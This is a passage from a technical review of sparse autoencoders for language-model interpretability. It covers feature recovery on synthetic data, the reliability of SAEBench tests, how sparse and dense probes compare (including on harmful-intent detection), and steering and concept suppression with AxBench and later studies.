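With synthetic data, researchers can compare a dictionary with the true features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and built each activation by adding an average of 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

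| Design | Recovered, features equally common (%) | Recovered, frequencies vary widely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9 | 43 |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9 |

When the 3,200 features were equally common, the BatchTopK autoencoder explained 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of them. When frequencies varied widely, as they probably do in language, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered almost only the most common features. A researcher who looked only at explained variance could not have told that most of the dictionary was wrong.

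The features in this test were unusually crowded, with one active feature for every 5 dimensions. The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B have one active latent for every 7 to 29 dimensions, although nobody knows how many features are active in the model itself. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered the features almost perfectly when they were equally common. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features, but the other designs learned a different dictionary that reconstructed the activations fairly well.

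TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, where it did no better than the other designs in Korznikov and colleagues' later tests. Recovery can also depend heavily on how the activations are scaled before training, as it did in Xiao and Wilson's synthetic experiments.

### What the standard tests measure

Researchers usually compare autoencoders for language models using SAEBench, a collection of indirect tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests.

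| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a concept, such as the language of a text, on only a few latents. |
| sae-probes | Do the same with 113 datasets instead of 5, and choose the classifier's settings more carefully. |
| Automatic labelling | Have one language model describe a latent and another use the description to predict when it is active. |
| RAVEL | Use latents to change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, and check that other facts stay the same. |
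| Spurious correlation removal | Train a classifier for profession on data where all the doctors are men, zero the latents most associated with gender, and measure how much of the bias disappears. |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Train classifiers for several professions, zero the latents that matter most to one of them, and check that the others still work. |

Chanin ran each test repeatedly on the same autoencoder to measure noise, and tracked the scores as new autoencoders trained. Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, to see whether better dictionaries got better scores. Automatic labelling and RAVEL need real language, so this check excluded them.

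Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation failed as measures of dictionary quality. When 500 latents were zeroed, one of the standard settings, scores on both tests fell during training, when they should have risen. On the synthetic data, the rank correlation between the spurious-correlation score and dictionary quality was −0.64 at this setting. At the usual setting of ten latents, it was 0.65, but a perfect dictionary still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. For targeted probe perturbation, the correlation at ten latents was about zero. Chanin recommends against using either test.

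Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the dictionaries were large enough to cover. The version with 113 datasets was the most reliable test overall. But even the better tests did not reliably rank similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and 4 of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant scored best for each random start.

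Chanin also deliberately damaged a trained autoencoder. One version had its decoder columns shuffled, so each latent was active on the same texts as before but wrote another latent's direction. Another version had all its weights randomized.

| Test | Trained | Decoder shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| sae-probes | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
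| Automatic labelling | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Shuffling had no effect on probing or labelling, because these tests use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. A dictionary can do well on both even if its decoder directions are completely wrong. Random weights also score fairly high on both tests, so a score of 0.74 may look like a partial success when the autoencoder has learned nothing.

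A dictionary's latents can also keep changing with more training data after its scores have levelled off. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and sparse probing scores at 5 million tokens were already close to those at 500 million, and automatic labelling scores were sometimes higher with less data. But for a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of the latents trained on 5 million tokens closely matched a latent in the 500-million-token dictionary, rising to 29 percent with 50 million tokens.

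Chanin's audit did not cover SAEBench's measures of absorption or unlearning, which is the removal of knowledge about a chosen subject.

### Partly frozen autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder could do on such tests if it were prevented from learning much of its dictionary. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the middle of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

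- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder columns keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder column can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder rows stay random, so training can change only the latents' thresholds and the decoder.

In their main comparison, the restricted versions scored 0.87 for automatic labelling, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for editing with RAVEL, while the fully trained versions scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. If dictionaries with largely random directions can score this well, high scores are poor evidence that a fully trained dictionary has found the model's features.

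However, these numbers come from different restricted versions. The table gives the results for the BatchTopK design with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
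| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came close to full training on probing but did much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched full training on editing but not on probing. The best frozen decoder drew its directions from a distribution with the same spread as real activations, so it wasn't purely random. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. At the later Gemma layer, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test could hardly have distinguished good dictionaries from bad ones.

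**How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn.** Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't have learned the model's features. They calculated that, for any given feature, the chance that even one of the 73,728 random starts lies within the 0.8 limit of it is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. So almost certainly no column can end up pointing exactly along a given feature.

But a column can point partly along a feature. If a vector of length 1 has a component of 0.8 along its random start, the rest of it has length

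$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

and training can point this part in any direction at right angles to the start. A column can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature, and the closest of 73,728 random directions about 0.09. The soft-frozen decoder can learn far more about the model than its name suggests, so its good editing score doesn't show that random directions are enough.

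A stricter limit of 0.95, which restricts the learned part of a column to a length of at most 0.31, gives stronger evidence. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but editing fell only to 0.68 and one-latent probing to 0.64. Even under this limit, a column can be more than three times as similar to a feature as the best random direction.

Both versions with a restricted decoder have a freely trained encoder. Chanin's shuffling experiment shows that labelling and probing scores depend only on the encoder, so good scores don't show whether the decoder's directions matter. The version with a frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for these tests, and it did worse. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on labelling, while the average score for full training was 0.90.

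Editing depends on the decoder, and the frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is well above the 0.29 that Chanin measured for random weights at the same layer of the same model. This may be because the test trains a mask to select which latents to swap between, say, Paris and Tokyo. Swapping enough latents can move an activation from one city towards the other even if no single latent corresponds to a country or a language.

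These results support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the usual tests can't validate a dictionary, because severely restricted autoencoders score too close to fully trained ones. The results don't support the broader claim that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a judgment on the method.

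### What would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would come from a trained model whose features researchers know independently. Models trained on board games come close, because researchers know the state of the board at every move. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that sparse autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess models than from models with random weights. But useful chess concepts aren't necessarily as rare as most concepts in language. A harder test would be to plant features in a language model, including some that occur only together with others, and check whether the dictionary separates them. Absorption is a reason to expect that current designs would often fail.

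For an ordinary language model, researchers could apply stricter tests before attributing a latent to the model. The latent should reappear in autoencoders with different random starts, widths and designs, and have no counterpart in a model with random weights. Changing it should also affect the output as its label predicts, more reliably than in any of the three restricted versions. Testing reproducibility alone would not detect absorption, and labelling and probing alone would not detect a wrong decoder.

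There may also be no single correct dictionary. If many features lie in shared planes or larger regions, several sets of latents may describe a region equally well, much as several sets of coordinates can describe the same map. Researchers could test this by taking two dictionaries that divide the same region differently and using each to predict the effect of altering the model's activations there. If the predictions always agree, the dictionaries differ only in how they describe the model; otherwise, the experiment would show which one is wrong about that region.

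## Whether sparse features detect a known concept better than a linear probe

A dictionary could be useful even if its latents aren't the model's own features, provided they help with a practical task such as detecting harmful requests. The usual tool for this is a dense probe, a linear probe that can put weight on every number in the activation. A sparse probe uses only a few latents:

1. Run labelled examples through the sparse autoencoder.
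2. For each latent, compare its average strength on the positive and negative examples.
3. Keep the *k* latents with the largest differences, and train a linear classifier on those alone.

Researchers didn't expect sparse probes to beat dense probes on data like the training set, because autoencoders lose information and learn without labels. They hoped sparse probes would do better out of distribution, on data that differs in kind from the training set. Suppose every harmful request in the training set is an instruction, while many of the harmless ones are questions. A question mark then helps predict the label, even on new examples from the same sources, but not on harmful questions from elsewhere. A dense probe can include a little of this cue in its direction without anyone noticing. A classifier that uses only a few latents, for concepts like danger and violence, should pick up fewer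 such cues.

### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this idea on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The probes had to detect whether a user's request had harmful intent, regardless of whether the model would refuse it. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from other datasets. Both sets included disguised requests, but the disguises in the out-of-distribution set did not appear in training.

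The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training set and over 0.999 on out-of-distribution data.

Single latents did much worse than the dense probe and could not fit the training set. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set. But these sparse probes transferred distinctly worse than the dense probe to the out-of-distribution set, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

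The original Gemma Scope dictionaries had not been trained on the chat model's own replies, which might have put them at a disadvantage. Finetuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap. Training new dictionaries entirely on chat data worked about as well as finetuning.

Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. The table shows how much lower the AUC of these probes was than that of probes trained on the original activations.

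| Dictionary | Training set | New examples of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A probe on the reconstruction can use every latent, so limiting the classifier to a few latents can't explain this drop. The reconstruction kept nearly all the information a probe needs to classify familiar requests, but lost some of what it needs for unfamiliar ones. With Gemma Scope, the probe on the reconstruction ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly out of distribution, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations.

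### Was the concept missing from the model or from the dictionary?

One possible explanation is that harmful intent isn't a basic feature of the model. Even a perfect dictionary might then spread it over dozens of latents, so no small set would capture it. The concept may also be fuzzy and depend on the labellers' values, although it would then be surprising that a single direction transfers almost perfectly.

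Alternatively, the model may represent harmful intent through a few basic features that the autoencoder missed or distorted, for example through absorption. Better training might fix this. The dictionary's latents for accidental cues may also be just as good as its latents for the real concept, in which case limiting a probe to fewer latents doesn't favor the real concept. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these problems contributed.

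Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not beat the dense probe, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't specifically a claim about sparse autoencoders. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap meant that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts, whatever the reason. The reply is convincing for someone who needs a detector, because the dense probe takes less compute and performs better. But the experiment can't show how accurately the dictionary describes the model.

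### DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. They said their probing results were disheartening but would not have led to this decision on their own. Other researchers had reported similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and most of the successes that included a fair comparison came from fairly niche settings. They thought sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

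They also had reservations about this conclusion. They did not think everyone should stop working on sparse autoencoders, and they expected dictionaries to remain useful for exploring puzzling model behaviour. They found it very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and saw Matryoshka autoencoders as encouraging. Team members disagreed about how much weight to give the probing test.

### A test on 113 datasets

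A result from one concept may not hold for others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

They imagined two researchers. One has five standard methods, including logistic regression (a dense linear probe) and small neural networks, and the other has the same five plus sparse probes. For each task, both pick the method that does best on validation data and are then scored on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and had a slightly lower average score than the first. An extra method can lower the test score because it sometimes does best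 on the validation data by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues then created four harder conditions in which sparse probes might have an advantage:

- **Little data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5 and 95 percent of examples are positive.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels are flipped at random.
- **Shifted data:** in eight tasks, the test examples differ from the training examples, for example by being in another language.

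For the last two conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression. Sparse probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in the first three conditions and generalised worse in the fourth.

In one of the shifted tasks, a latent with a clear meaning still failed. The probes had to detect the phrase "living room", first in English and then in French translation. The best latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Removing latents that looked irrelevant from the sparse probe raised its AUC by only 0.024, far less than it had lost in French. So the main problem was that the latent was narrower than the concept, not that the probe relied on accidental cues.

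**Reading more than one token.** Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that sparse probes slightly outperformed dense ones at detecting dangerous biology questions. Their sparse probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the same approach on 60 of their datasets, sparse probes won 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent. But the dense probes were still reading only the last token. A fairer comparison adds an attention probe, which learns one vector *q* for deciding which tokens matter and another, *v*, for classifying them:

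$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and the weights $a_t$ add up to 1. Sparse probes won only 8.7 percent of the time when the alternatives included attention probes.

### Finding flaws in datasets

Sparse autoencoders were more useful for checking the data. In an early version of DeepMind's experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. They found that only the harmless set contained questions, and removed this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison. A dense probe trained on the original data would probably have learned the same cues, so the dense probe's excellent score is partly due to the sparse autoencoder.

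Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A latent that responds mostly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts more often ended with a space.

In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed to respond to bad grammar but often didn't match the labels. Many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the combined vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels. That may overstate the problem, since native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13 percent. On the sentences that were apparently mislabelled, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent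 must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

Simpler methods found the same flaws. Logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled sentences in CoLA. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a dense probe trained on the other dataset over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. Dictionaries can still make such flaws quicker to find, because public ones often come with labelled features. They also separate several cues at once, whereas a dense probe has a single direction, so a weaker cue could go unnoticed.

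*Position* (2025) argues that the negative results apply only to known concepts and needn't discourage researchers from using dictionaries for discovery. But finding an unexpected cue in a dataset is a form of discovery, and simpler methods did that too.

### Results from 2026

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, shows the clearest reversal. Fomin combined 18 datasets, repeatedly trained classifiers on all but one, and tested them on the one left out. On Llama 3.1 8B, dense probes had an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for classifiers trained on latents. On Gemma 3 27B, classifiers trained on latents had an accuracy of 76.2 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for dense probes.

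Fomin's best dense probe for Gemma had low accuracy but an AUC of 0.920, so a badly placed cutoff between malicious and harmless may explain part of the low accuracy. The Llama result is less one-sided than the averages suggest. The latents gave higher accuracy than the dense probe on 9 of 17 test sets, but on the largest one they reached only 26 percent, compared with 63 for the dense probe. These classifiers could use all the latents, so they don't test whether using only a few keeps out accidental cues.

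Fomin found many latents that relied on cues specific to particular datasets. Of the 50 latents with the most weight, 28 percent on Llama and 44 percent on Gemma lost at least half their weight when a particular dataset was left out. Removing these latents on Llama barely changed the AUC, because others carried similar information. Dense probes also learned such cues. Their AUC on Llama was 0.996 when the test and training examples came from the same datasets, so DeepMind's near-perfect score out of distribution may not be typical.

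Two studies with synthetic data suggest that the probes' advantage comes at least partly from flaws in the dictionaries. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from 16,384 known feature directions. Some of the features occur together, and some are special cases of others, but every concept in the data is a basic feature by design. When each latent was used to detect its closest feature, the best autoencoders reached an average F1 score of only about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974. The dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

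Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested detectors on combinations of features that never occurred together in training. For each activation, they searched for the best sparse combination of directions instead of using an encoder, like the search that recovered the French statute in the first section. With the true directions, the search was about 97 percent accurate. With directions learned by an older method and at most 500 features, it reached 92 percent, compared with 83 for a linear probe, but with thousands of features it did worse than the probe. Running the same search with a sparse autoencoder's directions didn't help much, which suggests that the directions themselves were wrong.

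On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the search with learned directions averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 95.6 for a dense probe and 94.6 for a TopK autoencoder. Its lead over the dense probe was only 0.2 points, and the test texts were similar to the training texts.

New training methods have had mixed results. The autoencoders in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat earlier designs on the smaller set of probing tasks in SAEBench, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports no gain on those datasets. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, which may make latents less tied to particular words. One version detected 66 percent of passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another, even without telltale words such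 as "wait". Autoencoders trained on single tokens detected under 5 percent. Another version was the best at classifying scientific papers from later years, but only among autoencoders.

### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would compare dense and sparse probes on many concepts and several models, holding out whole datasets, as Fomin did. Both kinds of probe should read the same layer and be able to combine information from several tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that earlier studies differed in these choices and in the classifiers they used, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The experiment should also include new combinations of familiar concepts, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark tests this for natural language.

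Researchers could explain any remaining gap by planting a known feature in a language model, as in the previous section's test. If the sparse probe still did worse than the linear probe on that feature, the dictionary would be the cause. If it did well on the planted feature but badly on harmful intent, harmful intent is probably not a basic feature of the model.

Marks would prefer to test whether people can choose latents by their meaning when the available data can't separate the real concept from an accidental cue. For example, a person could remove the latents for gender when all the doctors in the training data are men, as in the previous section. In an earlier experiment of this kind, deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well, so a harder version would use a cue that can't be removed by deleting a list of words.

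## Which method edits behaviour better

A method that detects features well can still be poor at editing behaviour, so we can't tell from the probe results which method is best for changing a model's output. Early steering experiments usually tested one method on a few behaviours. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues compared twelve methods on the same concepts. The twelve included prompting and fine-tuning, the two ordinary ways of changing a model's behaviour.

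### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues set four tasks, one for each of two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each task has 500 concepts, with 144 training examples per concept. The concepts come from Gemma Scope's automatic labels, so each one has a latent that is supposed to match it. This helps sparse autoencoders, because no concept is missing from the dictionary, but it hurts them wherever a label is wrong.

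To test steering, they gave the edited model ten ordinary user instructions for each concept. They tried 14 strengths, picked the best one for that concept on five of the instructions, and scored the replies to the other five. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), for addressing the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

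$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the same scoring in *Steering LLMs?*. When they steered with a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking. The reply scored 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When they steered with a latent for China, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It scored 2 for concept and 1 for fluency, but 0 for instruction. The ordinary average of these scores is 1, but their harmonic mean is 0 because 1/*i* grows without limit as the instruction score *i* approaches zero. A score of 0 is appropriate because a reply that ignores the question is useless however well it covers the concept.

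The lowest score above zero is 1, for a reply that gets 1 on every criterion. A method that averages 0.17 therefore got zero on at least 83 percent of its replies.

The table averages the results over layers. Detection is the AUC on new texts, some of which use a word related to the concept but in a different sense. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the weights. LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues also count as fine-tuning, trains a small edit to the activations.

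| Method | Detection | Steering, Gemma 2 2B | Steering, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
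| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer the larger model. Among the methods that add a single vector, only ReFT-r1, which learns its vector partly from the vector's effect on the output, came close to fine-tuning. Difference in means beat the labelled latent on about 59 percent of concepts, counting ties as half a win, but both methods usually failed.

Choosing latents with the training examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Since detection improved so much, many of the original labels must have been wrong or too narrow. The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.91. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels often describe individual words rather than abstract ideas, and that this partly explained the latents' poor results.

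### Latents that respond to a concept and latents that produce it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. People usually choose a latent by the texts that activate it, but a latent can respond to a word in the input without making the model write that word.

Their test multiplies a latent's decoder column by the model's final matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If its probability is *p* and its rank is *r* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens, they compute

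$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

The output score is *P* with the latent amplified minus *P* without it.

One latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. It promotes the word "hair", and moderate steering produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. In both Gemma 2 models, latents in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and those in the last third had high output scores, but few latents had both.

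Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents above a minimum output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE latents, repeated without a minimum | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench result | 0.63 | 0.40 |

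Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they removed any latents. They suggest that their sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting score. Removing low-scoring latents raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31, but it also dropped the concepts those latents represented from the test. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, whereas the ReFT-r1 score used for comparison covers all 500 concepts.

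### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the automatic labels, using topic tags such as "baseball" that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of tokens in each post that activated it and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped latents with low output scores and tags with too few posts, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs in each forum. Then they clamped each of these latents in Gemma 2 9B and scored the replies by AxBench's rules.

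With tags from several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. The result held at a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used while developing the method.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. According to the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues also chose the strength separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen believed they had used one strength for all. Jørgensen and Hansen searched more thoroughly, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions per latent. As a control, they steered with 100 random latents under their original public labels, and these did worse than the latents matched to tags. More careful tuning is therefore unlikely to account for most of the gain.

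How the latents were selected explains some of the difference. The selected latents still steered better than random ones when scored under the old public labels. Surprisingly, leaving out the output score changed the results only modestly. Matching latents to the topic of a whole post may already favour those that affect the output, whereas automatic labelling often picks out single words.

Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so part of the gain comes from tags being easier concepts to write about. But on the concept score alone, the latents scored nearly as high as prompting, which they had not done with the old labels, so the tags must also describe the latents' effects more accurately. Jørgensen and Hansen did not vary selection, labels and tuning independently, so their results don't show exactly how much each contributed to the gain.

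Matching LoRA is also less impressive than it sounds, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's original concepts, and LoRA might have done better on the easier tags too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, after a search over learning rates, LoRA scored 0.91 on the original concepts with Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.64 in the original test. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with their method.

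So AxBench underestimated what a well-chosen latent can do. But someone who has labelled examples for choosing a latent could also use them to train ReFT-r1 or LoRA, and no one has yet compared these methods on the same labelled examples.

### Interpretable latents don't necessarily steer well

If automatic labelling scores predicted how well a sparse autoencoder steers a model, researchers could use them to choose one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether interpretability predicts steering in 90 sparse autoencoders, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by automatic labelling and steering by AxBench's rules, using 100 latents from each autoencoder.

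The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between labelling and steering scores was 0.30, so the autoencoder with the better labelling score also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active latents. There was no clear relationship among those with about 500 or more.

Wang and colleagues also proposed choosing latents by amplifying each one and measuring the change in −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the change is 0.69. They favour latents that cause large changes in either direction.

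| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Output score | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Change in token probability | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

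The interpretability score still described the whole autoencoder, not the latents that Wang and colleagues selected from it, so this result doesn't show that clearly labelled latents steer worse. But it fits the distinction between input and output, since automatic labelling only tests whether a description predicts when a latent is active.

### Partial suppression

AxBench tests whether a method can add a concept, but developers often want to remove one. The obvious way is to set the relevant latents to zero, which also removes whatever else those latents contribute. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, instead reduced each latent according to how typical its current strength was of the unwanted concept. If π is the probability that strength *z* came from a text with that concept, they replace *z* with

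$$z' = (1 - \pi)\,z$$

Suppose the texts are about either sports or business, and a strength of 2 is three times as likely in sports texts. Then π is 0.75, and the strength falls from 2 to 0.5. A strength that is equally likely in both falls only by half. The method does not change unusual strengths, because the estimate of π is unreliable for them.

They tested this on five classification datasets, measuring how much more accuracy fell for the target class than for the others. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On news topics in Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, partial suppression and zeroing both reduced accuracy on the target topic by 60 percentage points more than on the others. But perplexity rose by 0.2 with partial suppression and by 4.8 with zeroing.

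Fereidouni and colleagues also made the same edits to individual activation coordinates. Partial suppression worked better on latents than on coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons, but zeroing did so in only 19. Latent editing's poor reputation may therefore come partly from crude edits. However, single coordinates are a weak baseline, and the experiment doesn't include a difference in means, so it doesn't show whether latents are better than a contrastive direction for removing a concept.

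### Using contrast pairs to choose latents

Many researchers now combine the two approaches. They run contrast pairs through a sparse autoencoder, choose a set *F* of latents that differ between the two sides, and add up their decoder columns. In the simplest version, which *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses to change the language of a model's output, each latent's weight is the difference in its average strength:

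$$v = \sum_{i \in F} \big(\bar{z}_i^{\,+} - \bar{z}_i^{\,-}\big)\, d_i$$

If *F* contains every latent, this is the difference between the average reconstructions, which is the ordinary difference in means without the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Leaving a latent out of *F* removes its contribution from that vector. In the earlier flattery example, the contrastive vector was (3, 1), and its second coordinate came from the length of the replies. If the dictionary has one latent for flattery at (1, 0) and another for length at (0, 1), the researcher can leave out the length latent and steer with (3, 0). This works without matched pairs, but the dictionary must separate flattery from length.

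Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared several ways of choosing the latents against plain contrastive vectors. The table gives success rates in percent for three tasks: handling conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge, changing sentiment, and avoiding toxic text.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: conflicts / sentiment / toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: conflicts / sentiment / toxicity |
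|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38 / 38 / 63 | 41 / 39 / 63 |
| Contrastive vector | 64 / 45 / 68 | 60 / 42 / 71 |
| Linear probe | 65 / 48 / 71 | 42 / 45 / 63 |
| Latents with the largest difference in strength | 68 / 60 / 81 | 58 / 47 / 74 |
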